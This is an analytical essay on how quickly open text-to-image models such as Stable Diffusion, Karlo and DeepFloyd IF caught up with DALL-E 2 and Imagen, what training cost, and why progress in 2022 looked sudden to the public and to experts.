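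Stable Diffusion was the next version of this work. Esser, by then at the software company Runway, and Rombach, at LMU Munich, led its development, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Stability AI, a London company founded by the former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque, supplied the computing power.

Researchers got access to Stable Diffusion before the public did. Kirn's *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release* (2022) reported their access on 10 August, 126 days after the announcement of DALL-E 2. The public release followed on 22 August, the date of a post by Mostaque that appears in PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022). That date confirms the figure of 138 days from the DALL-E 2 announcement to the public release.

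The public version, 1.4, needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, so it could run on many home computers. Its licence allowed commercial use but made users responsible for using it legally and ethically.

According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from the research group behind latent diffusion, the developers first trained the model on pictures at 256 by 256 pixels and then at 512 by 512. In the later stages, they used only pictures that a program had rated as attractive and probably free of watermarks. This program used CLIP and was trained on ratings by Stable Diffusion's early testers. Adding up the steps for version 1.4 gives about 2.4 billion training examples, compared with 3.2 billion for version 1.5, which came out that October.

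The lag is 138 days if DALL-E 2 is the starting point. GLIDE was about as realistic in December 2021, so the open models arguably took at least eight months to reach that level. For people without an invitation to DALL-E 2, there was no lag, because they could use Stable Diffusion in August and DALL-E 2 only in September.

### Was Stable Diffusion as good?

Stable Diffusion matched DALL-E 2 on FID but not in the available human ratings. Version 1.5 scored 9.62 on COCO and DALL-E 2 scored 10.39, but differences in software or sampling could easily produce that gap.

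The students in the 2022 multi-task benchmark rated DALL-E 2 clearly higher than Stable Diffusion on counting and faces. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* also judged DALL-E 2 better. DALL-E 2's pictures were twice as wide and high.

CompVis listed further weaknesses of Stable Diffusion. It couldn't write legible text, often failed at prompts such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere, and sometimes drew faces badly. Its autoencoder also lost some detail. DALL-E 2 had trouble with lettering and prompts about cubes too, so these two faults don't show that Stable Diffusion was worse. They do matter when comparing Stable Diffusion with Imagen, which Google had built to handle harder prompts.

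Nobody outside Google could run Imagen in 2022, so there was no independent side-by-side test. The indirect evidence suggests that Stable Diffusion was clearly behind. Its FID was worse, at 9.62 against Imagen's 7.27, and its text encoder was much weaker. CompVis' *README from CompViz/stable-diffusion* lists a CLIP encoder with 123 million parameters, while Imagen's T5-XXL had 4.6 billion, about 37 times as many. Google's raters had preferred T5-XXL to a CLIP encoder on hard prompts, so the encoder alone probably put Stable Diffusion at a disadvantage.

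Stable Diffusion was the first widely usable open model of this generation. By August 2022, open models had come close to DALL-E 2 but had not matched the best closed models, since Imagen had already overtaken DALL-E 2 in May.

### Karlo, a copy of DALL-E 2's design

Karlo followed the design in OpenAI's paper and, like DALL-E 2, has a prior, a decoder and an upsampler. Kakao Brain, the AI laboratory of the South Korean internet company Kakao, released it on 1 December 2022 (Choi, *Kakao Brain Unveils AI Artist 'Karlo 1.0' Model*).

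Kakao Brain's *Karlo v1 alpha* used the text encoder from OpenAI's public CLIP in its decoder instead of a newly trained one. It also enlarged images from 64 to 256 pixels in fewer steps, with six ordinary diffusion steps followed by a seventh in which a network trained partly like a GAN added the fine detail. Karlo stopped at 256 pixels, without DALL-E 2's final enlargement to 1,024.

Karlo's best FID on COCO was 14.43, about 39% worse than DALL-E 2's 10.39. Some of that difference comes from the guidance scale. Kakao Brain used 4 for the prior and 8 for the decoder, while OpenAI reported DALL-E 2's score at 1.25. Karlo would probably have scored better at a lower scale too.

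Karlo's smaller training set and model size may explain some of the remaining gap in quality. It was trained on 115 million image-text pairs, less than half of the 250 million used for DALL-E 2's image networks. It has 3.3 billion parameters in total, compared with 5.5 billion for DALL-E 2. Karlo therefore shows that outsiders could build a working version of the design, but not that they could reproduce DALL-E 2's quality.

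By the time Karlo appeared as an open model based on DALL-E 2's design, Stable Diffusion 1.5 already had a better FID with a simpler design that had no prior. Open developers who wanted good pictures therefore had little reason to copy DALL-E 2.

### DeepFloyd IF, a copy of Imagen's design

DeepFloyd, a laboratory within Stability AI, did the same for Imagen with its model IF. Willison (2023), in *IF by DeepFloyd Lab*, noted the model's release on 28 April 2023 and wrote that it followed Google's Imagen paper. Like Imagen, IF has a frozen T5-XXL text encoder and a base model followed by two upsamplers.

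Stability AI reported an FID of 6.66 on COCO for DeepFloyd, slightly better than Imagen's 7.27. The difference is too small to mean much, given the usual errors in FID, but DeepFloyd still did much better than Karlo. Its largest base model had 4.3 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for Imagen's, and the extra size may have made up for weaknesses elsewhere. DeepFloyd's training set was about the same size as Google's, with 1 billion captioned images left from LAION's public data after the removal of duplicates, watermarked pictures and other unwanted material.

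The FID score doesn't show how well DeepFloyd IF followed prompts, which was Imagen's main strength. Stability AI promoted the model's ability to write clear text in images, but when Willison asked for a raccoon holding a sign that reads "I will eat your trash", it didn't quite get the words right. One picture is weak evidence. A proper comparison with Imagen on DrawBench would test prompt-following far better than FID does.

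DeepFloyd IF was also less usable than Stable Diffusion. Its first licence allowed only non-commercial research. Stability AI held back the last upsampler at first and suggested using one from Stable Diffusion instead. According to The Decoder's *DeepFloyd IF is a crazy good text-to-image model*, the largest version needed 16 gigabytes of memory for 256-pixel pictures and 24 gigabytes for 1,024-pixel ones. Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 gigabytes. This copy of Imagen's design arrived eleven months after the original, and it still wasn't a practical replacement for many users.

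### Why the lag was short

Stable Diffusion appeared so soon after DALL-E 2 mainly because its developers had started earlier. They had published latent diffusion in December 2021, more than three months before OpenAI announced its model. The 138 days between the two releases therefore don't show how long it took to copy DALL-E 2. Karlo and DeepFloyd IF give a better idea of how long copying took, although nobody knows when their developers began work.

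Published research and code saved the open developers a lot of time. OpenAI and Google kept their best weights private but described their methods in detail. Stability AI said that Stable Diffusion drew on ideas from DALL-E 2, Imagen and Crowson's work on guided diffusion. CompVis took the idea of a frozen text encoder from the Imagen paper, which was only three months old when Stable Diffusion came out. Rombach and colleagues also wrote that their code built heavily on the code OpenAI released in 2021 with its guided diffusion paper.

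OpenAI had also made CLIP's weights public. Stable Diffusion used a CLIP text encoder, Karlo used CLIP in both its prior and its decoder, and LAION used a CLIP-based program to select attractive pictures. Without these weights, each project would have needed to train a similar network first. The open models therefore relied partly on the company they were competing with.

Training data was the other large obstacle, because OpenAI and Google didn't publish theirs. LAION, a German non-profit, largely removed this obstacle by compiling public lists of captioned images on the web. Latent diffusion, Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF all used these lists. Karlo used other public collections, chiefly COYO.

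### How much did it cost?

CompVis gives Stable Diffusion's training time as 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors. With 256 of them running at once, that comes to

150,000 / 256 ≈ 586 hours

or about 24 days. Mostaque put the market price at $600,000, which means $4 per processor-hour. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, gives about $300,000, also citing Mostaque. The two amounts would fit together if the second assumed a price of $2 an hour.

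The number of hours is rough too. CompVis lists 150,000 for version 1.1, the least trained version, and Kang and colleagues use the same total for version 1.5. The total can't be exact for both, because version 1.5 trained for more than three times as many steps.

Working in a compressed space made training faster. Rombach and colleagues compared models with the same number of parameters on inpainting, which means filling in a missing part of a picture. Models that worked on compressed images processed about three times as many training images per second as one that worked on pixels. After six passes through the data, their FID was about 15 to 16, compared with 24.7 for the pixel model. On ImageNet, with the same computing budget and number of training steps, the model that shrank each side of the image by a factor of 8 scored 38 FID points better than the pixel model.

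Stable Diffusion took more chip time to train than Imagen. It used 150,000 hours, or 6,250 chip days, against Imagen's 4,755. Mostaque guessed that DALL-E 2 had needed about a million A100 hours, nearly seven times as many as Stable Diffusion. He ran a rival company, so his guess is weak evidence that Stable Diffusion needed less compute. Latent diffusion had a clearer advantage in running the finished model.

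The price of one training run also leaves out failed experiments, staff and data preparation. Stability AI had a cluster of more than 4,000 A100s, and the run used only about 6% of them. Stability AI repeats a Business Insider report that the company's operations and cloud computing had cost more than $50 million. Many companies could afford a single run, but a laboratory ready to attempt one cost much more.

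Stability AI paid for Stable Diffusion before it had large investors. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024), in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder*, report that the company raised money from family, friends and smaller investors and was behind on its bills to Amazon, which rented it the processors. Its $101 million round, led by the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed, closed on 19 September 2022, four weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release. Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Raises Seed Round at $1 Billion Value* (2022) reported the round on 17 October. The money came too late to explain the model's quick release, though it may have helped to pay for DeepFloyd IF.

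Training costs fell quickly once the method was public. Clark reports that within months Mosaic, a company specialising in efficient training, worked out how to train a comparable model for $160,000. By May 2023 it had trained a decent version from scratch for less than $50,000.

### What a short lag implies

Outsiders built comparable models, so DALL-E 2 and Imagen probably didn't depend on undisclosed methods or data. The strongest evidence is DeepFloyd IF, which reached Imagen's FID using a published design and public data. The evidence is weaker for DALL-E 2, because its only close copy scored worse. OpenAI may have had better data or training settings that it didn't describe, but Stable Diffusion came close to DALL-E 2's quality without them.

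The short lag also suggests that the field would have made similar progress if OpenAI had never announced DALL-E 2. Latent diffusion was already in development, and it drew on the same public ideas about diffusion, guidance and text encoders.

A short lag doesn't show that the original gain was gradual. Whether there was a trend break depends on how far the first group moved ahead of earlier results, not on how quickly others caught up. Latent diffusion nearly matched GLIDE's FID after four months, but that doesn't change the size of GLIDE's gain over DALL-E.

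Quick copying can even be a sign of a sudden advance. When a new method works much better than the old ones and is simple to describe, as classifier-free guidance was, other groups have good reason to adopt it at once. Improvements that depend on years of small engineering refinements may be harder to copy.

### The gap since 2023

Training a model of 2022 quality is no longer expensive. *Stretching Each Dollar* describes a model with 1.16 billion parameters that cost $1,890 to train on 37 million images and reached an FID of 12.7 on COCO, about the same as the open latent diffusion model of April 2022. The paper puts this cost at 1/118 of Stable Diffusion's, which implies that Stable Diffusion cost about $223,000 to train, less than either of Mostaque's figures.

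Such cheap models match old results but not the best current ones. Open developers have also kept releasing much stronger models. Alibaba's Qwen-Image and one version of FLUX.2, both from 2025 and both with downloadable weights, are much larger than Stable Diffusion and handle text much better.

The gap between open models and the closed models of 2026 is harder to measure than the lags above. Public arenas are a better guide than FID, but a closed service may rewrite a user's prompt before generating the image, and its rating would then reflect the rewriting as well as the image model.

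The lags of 2022 and 2023 are an unreliable guide to this gap. In 2022, open developers could read, within weeks of building their own systems, how DALL-E 2 and Imagen worked. Most companies behind the leading closed models now publish too little about their designs for anyone to copy them, so open developers have to build comparable models independently.

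## Why did progress look sudden to the public in 2022?

Human raters saw the largest gains in DALL-E (January 2021) and GLIDE (December 2021), but most people noticed text-to-image models only between April and September 2022. By then they could type their own prompts, and the pictures were good enough to be funny or useful. Both changes can make steady progress look sudden, as can larger pictures and careful selection of examples. DALL-E mini helps separate these explanations because it became famous with pictures far worse than the best of the time.

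### When people noticed

*How AI Nightmares Took Over Twitter* (2022), a newsletter from the social-media monitoring company Brandwatch, describes two waves of attention before the summer. The original DALL-E drew news stories and online discussion in January 2021, but interest soon faded outside the AI community. Interest returned in April 2022, when 7,600 people posted about DALL-E 2 in its launch week. GLIDE appeared between the two models, but the newsletter doesn't mention it.

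*Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki et al., 2024) also left out GLIDE, although it selected tools partly by the enthusiasm for them on Twitter. Its image tools were DALL-E, Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, DreamStudio (Stability AI's web service) and Craiyon, the later name of DALL-E mini. The two omissions suggest that GLIDE got very little attention outside the field, though they don't prove that nobody there noticed it.

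DALL-E mini spread much faster than either OpenAI model. It went online on 30 July 2021, but at the end of May 2022 it was still getting only about 40 mentions a day. On 4 June a Tumblr user posted some of its pictures, and by 10 June more than 4,600 people were mentioning it. If both numbers are daily counts, mentions doubled about every day and a half. Brandwatch concludes that the imitation created far more interest than OpenAI's own announcements had.

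Other signs of attention point to the summer. *Cosmopolitan* published a cover made with DALL-E 2 in June, which Tech Brew's *DALL-E 2 now has a million spots up for grabs* (2022) calls the first AI-generated magazine cover. At the end of August, Jason Allen won first prize in a digital-art category at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he made using Midjourney, and newspapers around the world reported the argument that followed. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) counted Reddit posts whose authors said they had used AI. These posts rose from early 2022 and peaked around August, even though total image posts had been falling for a year.

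The rise looks less abrupt in the number of pictures posted. For *TWIGMA*, Chen and Zou (2023) collected about 800,000 AI-generated images posted on Twitter from January 2021 to March 2023, and they describe the growth in such tweets as steady. They found the tweets through 19 hashtags, some of which named models that didn't exist until 2022, so the collection may miss earlier pictures. Still, a community was sharing AI art before most people had heard of it.

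Search data is less helpful, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and drew far more interest. Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, found that worldwide searches about AI had roughly tripled since OpenAI announced DALL-E 2's beta, but his data runs to February 2023. American searches for OpenAI rose about fifteenfold in the months after ChatGPT's announcement, so DALL-E 2 had evidently not made the company widely known. In South Africa, searches for "ai art" and "ai generator" rose by more than 5,000%, according to George Herald's *Google reveals South Africans searching for AI at record numbers* (2023). The starting number was probably very small.

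After filtering, Murayama and colleagues had about 2.0 million tweets about the five image tools, and 4.4 million about ChatGPT from its first five months alone. The image models of 2022 drew a lot of public attention, but it was modest by the standards of the following year.

### Access

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 in stages, which makes it possible to see how use changed while the model stayed broadly the same.

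| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Use reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people | |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | Over 3 million images in total |
| 20 July | 1 million people from the waiting list, over several weeks | |
| 28 September | Anyone who signed up | Over 1.5 million users and 2 million images a day |
| 3 November | Anyone, and developers could add it to their own apps | Over 3 million users and 4 million images a day |

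DALL·E 2 users made about 71,000 images a day over the first six weeks, based on the total in Jang's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). By the time of OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), they were making about 28 times as many a day. OpenAI had added editing tools and improved its filters in the meantime, but it hadn't announced a better model. It had also started to charge, offering 50 free prompts in the first month, 15 in each later month and 115 more for $15 (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). Use doubled over the next five weeks, by the time of OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

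Anyone who judged progress by the number of AI pictures they came across would have seen a surge between May and September, nearly all of it because more people were given access to the models. Comparing public attention with the dates when models improved and the dates when they opened to users can help separate the effect of access from a real jump in quality. For DALL-E 2, use rose as access opened.

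Google's raters clearly preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 on hard prompts, but the public couldn't use Imagen, and Murayama and colleagues don't include it among the tools they say attracted enthusiasm. If better pictures were enough to attract the public, Imagen should have drawn at least as much attention as DALL-E 2.

However, open access wasn't enough by itself. Anyone could use DALL-E mini for ten months before it became popular, and anyone with some programming skill could run the small version of GLIDE from December 2021. People also didn't need access to take an interest. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* describes weeks when DALL-E 2's pictures took over the writer's Twitter feed, although only a few thousand people could use the model. Many of those users took requests from their followers, which gave outsiders some of the fun of typing a prompt.

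### A usefulness threshold

Boris Dayma, the engineer who built DALL-E mini, told Al-Sibai in *The Creator of That Viral Image Generating AI* that the model "reached a certain threshold of quality where it became viral". The first version could draw a beach at sunset but little more complicated than that. Dayma kept improving it, and he says in Rao's *How the author of DALL-E Mini created the ultimate meme maker* that it took off once it could combine more things in one picture and draw recognisable celebrities. People could then ask for scenes such as Yoda robbing a liquor store.

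Steady progress can produce a sudden rise in usefulness when a model has to get several things right in the same picture. Suppose a picture needs five correct details for its joke to work, and a model gets each one right half the time. If the details are independent, only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of its pictures will work. At 70% per detail the share is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. Accuracy per detail has less than doubled, but the share of usable pictures has risen about nineteenfold.

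If attention surged because image quality passed a threshold, measured quality should rise smoothly while use takes off, whereas a real jump in quality would also appear in the measurements. Nobody seems to have published a series of scores for DALL-E mini's successive versions, so the evidence here is Dayma's memory and *Text-to-Image Goes Viral*, a newsletter article that also credits upgrades for the model's sudden popularity.

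The threshold can't explain the exact date. Mentions of DALL-E mini rose about a hundredfold in ten days, and the model can't have improved nearly that much in that time. Better pictures probably allowed the model to spread, and then a popular post set off the usual chain of people copying each other.

The threshold also depends on the use. The Decoder's *DALL-E Mini becomes Craiyon and hopefully the confusion stops now* described DALL-E mini's pictures as very blurry and often nightmarish, and didn't consider them serious competition for DALL-E 2. Those flaws hardly mattered for a joke, and sometimes they helped. One favourite was "crungus", a made-up word for which the model drew a monster. By July, OpenAI's users were planning children's books, storyboards and concept art for games, which required much better pictures than DALL-E mini could produce.

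DALL-E mini is strong evidence that public attention is a bad guide to the state of the art. In June 2022 it drew more attention than any better model had, even though GLIDE had come out about half a year earlier and Imagen a few weeks earlier. Anyone who judged progress by social media would have dated a large jump to the week this rather poor model became popular.

### Resolution and presentation

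OpenAI said DALL-E 2's pictures had "four times greater resolution" than the original DALL-E's, and Silicon Republic's *DALL-E is now available to everyone without a waitlist* (2022) repeats the phrase. The pictures were four times as wide and four times as high, so they had sixteen times as many pixels. GLIDE's pictures were the same size as the original DALL-E's. A reader who saw pictures from all three models at full size would have noticed DALL-E 2's sharpness first.

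Higher resolution could explain much of the impression that DALL-E 2 made in April 2022. When OpenAI's raters compared DALL-E 2 with GLIDE at 256 pixels, they found the two nearly equal in realism. A full test would also show people the same pictures at 1,024 pixels. If DALL-E 2 seemed far better only at the larger size, most of the leap would come from the networks that enlarge the picture. The higher resolution was a real improvement but hardly a new ability, since GANs had made faces of that size in 2017.

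OpenAI was also unusually good at publicity. Matt White, an AI researcher and author, told VentureBeat (2023) that the original DALL-E got so much attention because OpenAI promoted it to the general public as well as researchers. For DALL-E 2, the company ran an Instagram account for the model's images and showed pictures from DALL-E and DALL-E 2 side by side for the same prompt, such as a fox in a field in the style of Claude Monet. Leaving GLIDE out of the comparison made the improvement look larger.

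But DALL-E mini had no publicity department, and its users shared grids of nine small, smeared pictures. These spread further than OpenAI's polished images, so size and presentation can't explain the public reaction to DALL-E mini in June, though they may help explain the reaction to DALL-E 2 in April.

### Selected samples

In the spring of 2022, most people saw only the DALL-E 2 pictures that someone chose to share. In the World Economic Forum's *Give this AI a few words of description*, a researcher who had written painting programs himself praises the model highly but says he had to sift through many outputs and try different prompts. DALL-E 2 produced ten pictures per prompt at first and later six. If one picture in five is good, a set of ten contains at least one good picture about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so a user who shares only the best of each set makes the model look far more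 reliable than it is.

People then select again by sharing the pictures they like most. Early users had made 3 million images by the middle of May, so even if only one in 10,000 became popular, there would still be 300 remarkable pictures. OpenAI further narrowed the sample by asking early users not to share photorealistic pictures with faces. The Colorado prize-winner was also a selected picture, so it is weak evidence of what Midjourney usually produced.

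Selecting the best pictures explains why the models looked better than they were, but it explains less well why they seemed to improve so suddenly. OpenAI was already showing pictures selected by CLIP in January 2021, so selection could have created a false jump only if it was stronger in 2022. It may have been, because thousands of users were by then searching for good prompts as well as good pictures.

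Researchers can remove this selection effect by fixing the prompts in advance and showing raters every picture, or a random choice of them. The DrawBench comparison did roughly this, and Imagen still clearly beat DALL-E 2, so selection can't account for all of the progress in 2022. DALL-E mini's grids also reduced selection, since they usually showed all nine pictures, including failures. Users still chose which grids to post, but people shared them even though they could see how uneven the results were.

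None of the four explanations accounts for every case. DALL-E mini was open to the public but became popular only after its pictures improved, while DALL-E 2 attracted attention before most people could use it. Public access combined with a usefulness threshold fits the dates best, with resolution and publicity adding to the effect in April.

### Were the experts surprised too?

Surprise among experts would be better evidence of a break than surprise among the public, because experts could read the papers as they came out. If an expert who had followed GLIDE was still astonished by DALL-E 2, a lack of access to the research wouldn't explain it.

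Aditya Ramesh, who led the work on DALL-E and helped build DALL-E 2, told VentureBeat in January 2023 that he had expected the technology to become useful to consumers, but not so quickly. At first he thought DALL-E 2 would be just an update. When his colleague Alex Nichol first tried classifier-free guidance, Ramesh said, "none of us were expecting such a drastic improvement in the results".

This fits the large gain that guidance produced in GLIDE's human ratings. The team was already using guidance in GLIDE in 2021, so the developers were apparently surprised at about the time of the measured gain, months before the public was.

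Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that diffusion was a breakthrough "that most of us working in the area did not see". She was talking about the release of DALL-E 2 in April 2022, when guided diffusion had been public for eleven months and GLIDE for nearly four. Some of those experts, like the public, may have been surprised because they hadn't been following the papers.

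Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, says in the same article that it had been clear for years that this was coming. He recalls telling a journalist in 2016 that within a few years people would be able to describe any image and have AI produce it. If he remembers correctly, the forecast was impressive, though "a few years" is vague and the models of 2022 still failed on many descriptions.

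These statements suggest real surprise, especially about guidance, which counts somewhat in favour of a break. But the evidence is very thin, because it comes from three people in one news article, looking back after the models had succeeded. Developers have reason to present their work as a breakthrough, and people tend to remember the predictions they got right. Ramesh also expected the general direction and was surprised only by the speed. Forecasts made before April 2022, with dates and probabilities attached, would be much stronger evidence.

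### Scott Alexander's bet

Scott Alexander's bet on prompt fidelity has precise terms, unlike those recollections, but he made it in June 2022, after DALL-E 2. It is therefore evidence of what people expected next, not of whether they had predicted DALL-E 2. Alexander had guessed that a few months of research would fix most of the model's trouble with complicated prompts. A reader, Vitor, replied that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", or about as hard as building human-level AI.

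Alexander bet $100 that by June 2025 a model could draw three of five prompts with every detail correct, given ten tries at each. The prompts included an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick, and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert.

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won his bet. According to Astral Codex Ten, Imagen passed three prompts and Parti two, while DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion passed none. Imagen did not generate people, so he had to replace them with robots. Google had presented Imagen before the bet began, but Alexander needed three months to persuade someone at Google to run his prompts, so even a keen follower of the field saw its progress late.

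Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI output, asked ten of its raters to check the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of a cat in a top hat. The ten split evenly over the llama, because the "bell" looked more like a globe. Nobody thought the fox was wearing lipstick or that the robot farmer looked like a farmer. Only the cat prompt clearly passed, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

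Surge AI also had 20 raters compare Imagen with DALL-E 2. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, a much narrower win than Google reported on DrawBench. However, five prompts are far too few to be conclusive, and one of them was ambiguous.

Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, traces the results up to the deadline.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
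| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT's image generator | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

This kind of test exaggerates small improvements, which may make the final jump from three to five look like a break. Suppose again that each prompt has five independent details. A model that gets each detail right half the time has a 27% chance of drawing at least one perfect picture in ten tries, so it would pass one or two of the five prompts. A model that gets each detail right 70% of the time has an 84% chance, so it would pass about four.

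Both sides misjudged the pace. A model that was clearly not human-level AI solved Vitor's problem, but this took three years rather than the months Alexander expected. Prediction market users were also too optimistic, giving a 62% chance that a model would pass by the end of 2023. Informed people had underestimated progress before 2022, but after that year's excitement they could evidently overestimate it just as easily.

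In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won his bet but denies that image models have mastered complicated prompts. The bet's five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on similar pictures. When Marcus asked the same ChatGPT model for five characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, it failed four times in a row. It did succeed with another of his prompts, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which suggests that it had learned more than the prompts in the bet. Marcus calls the model markedly better than DALL-E 2, but predicts that failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.
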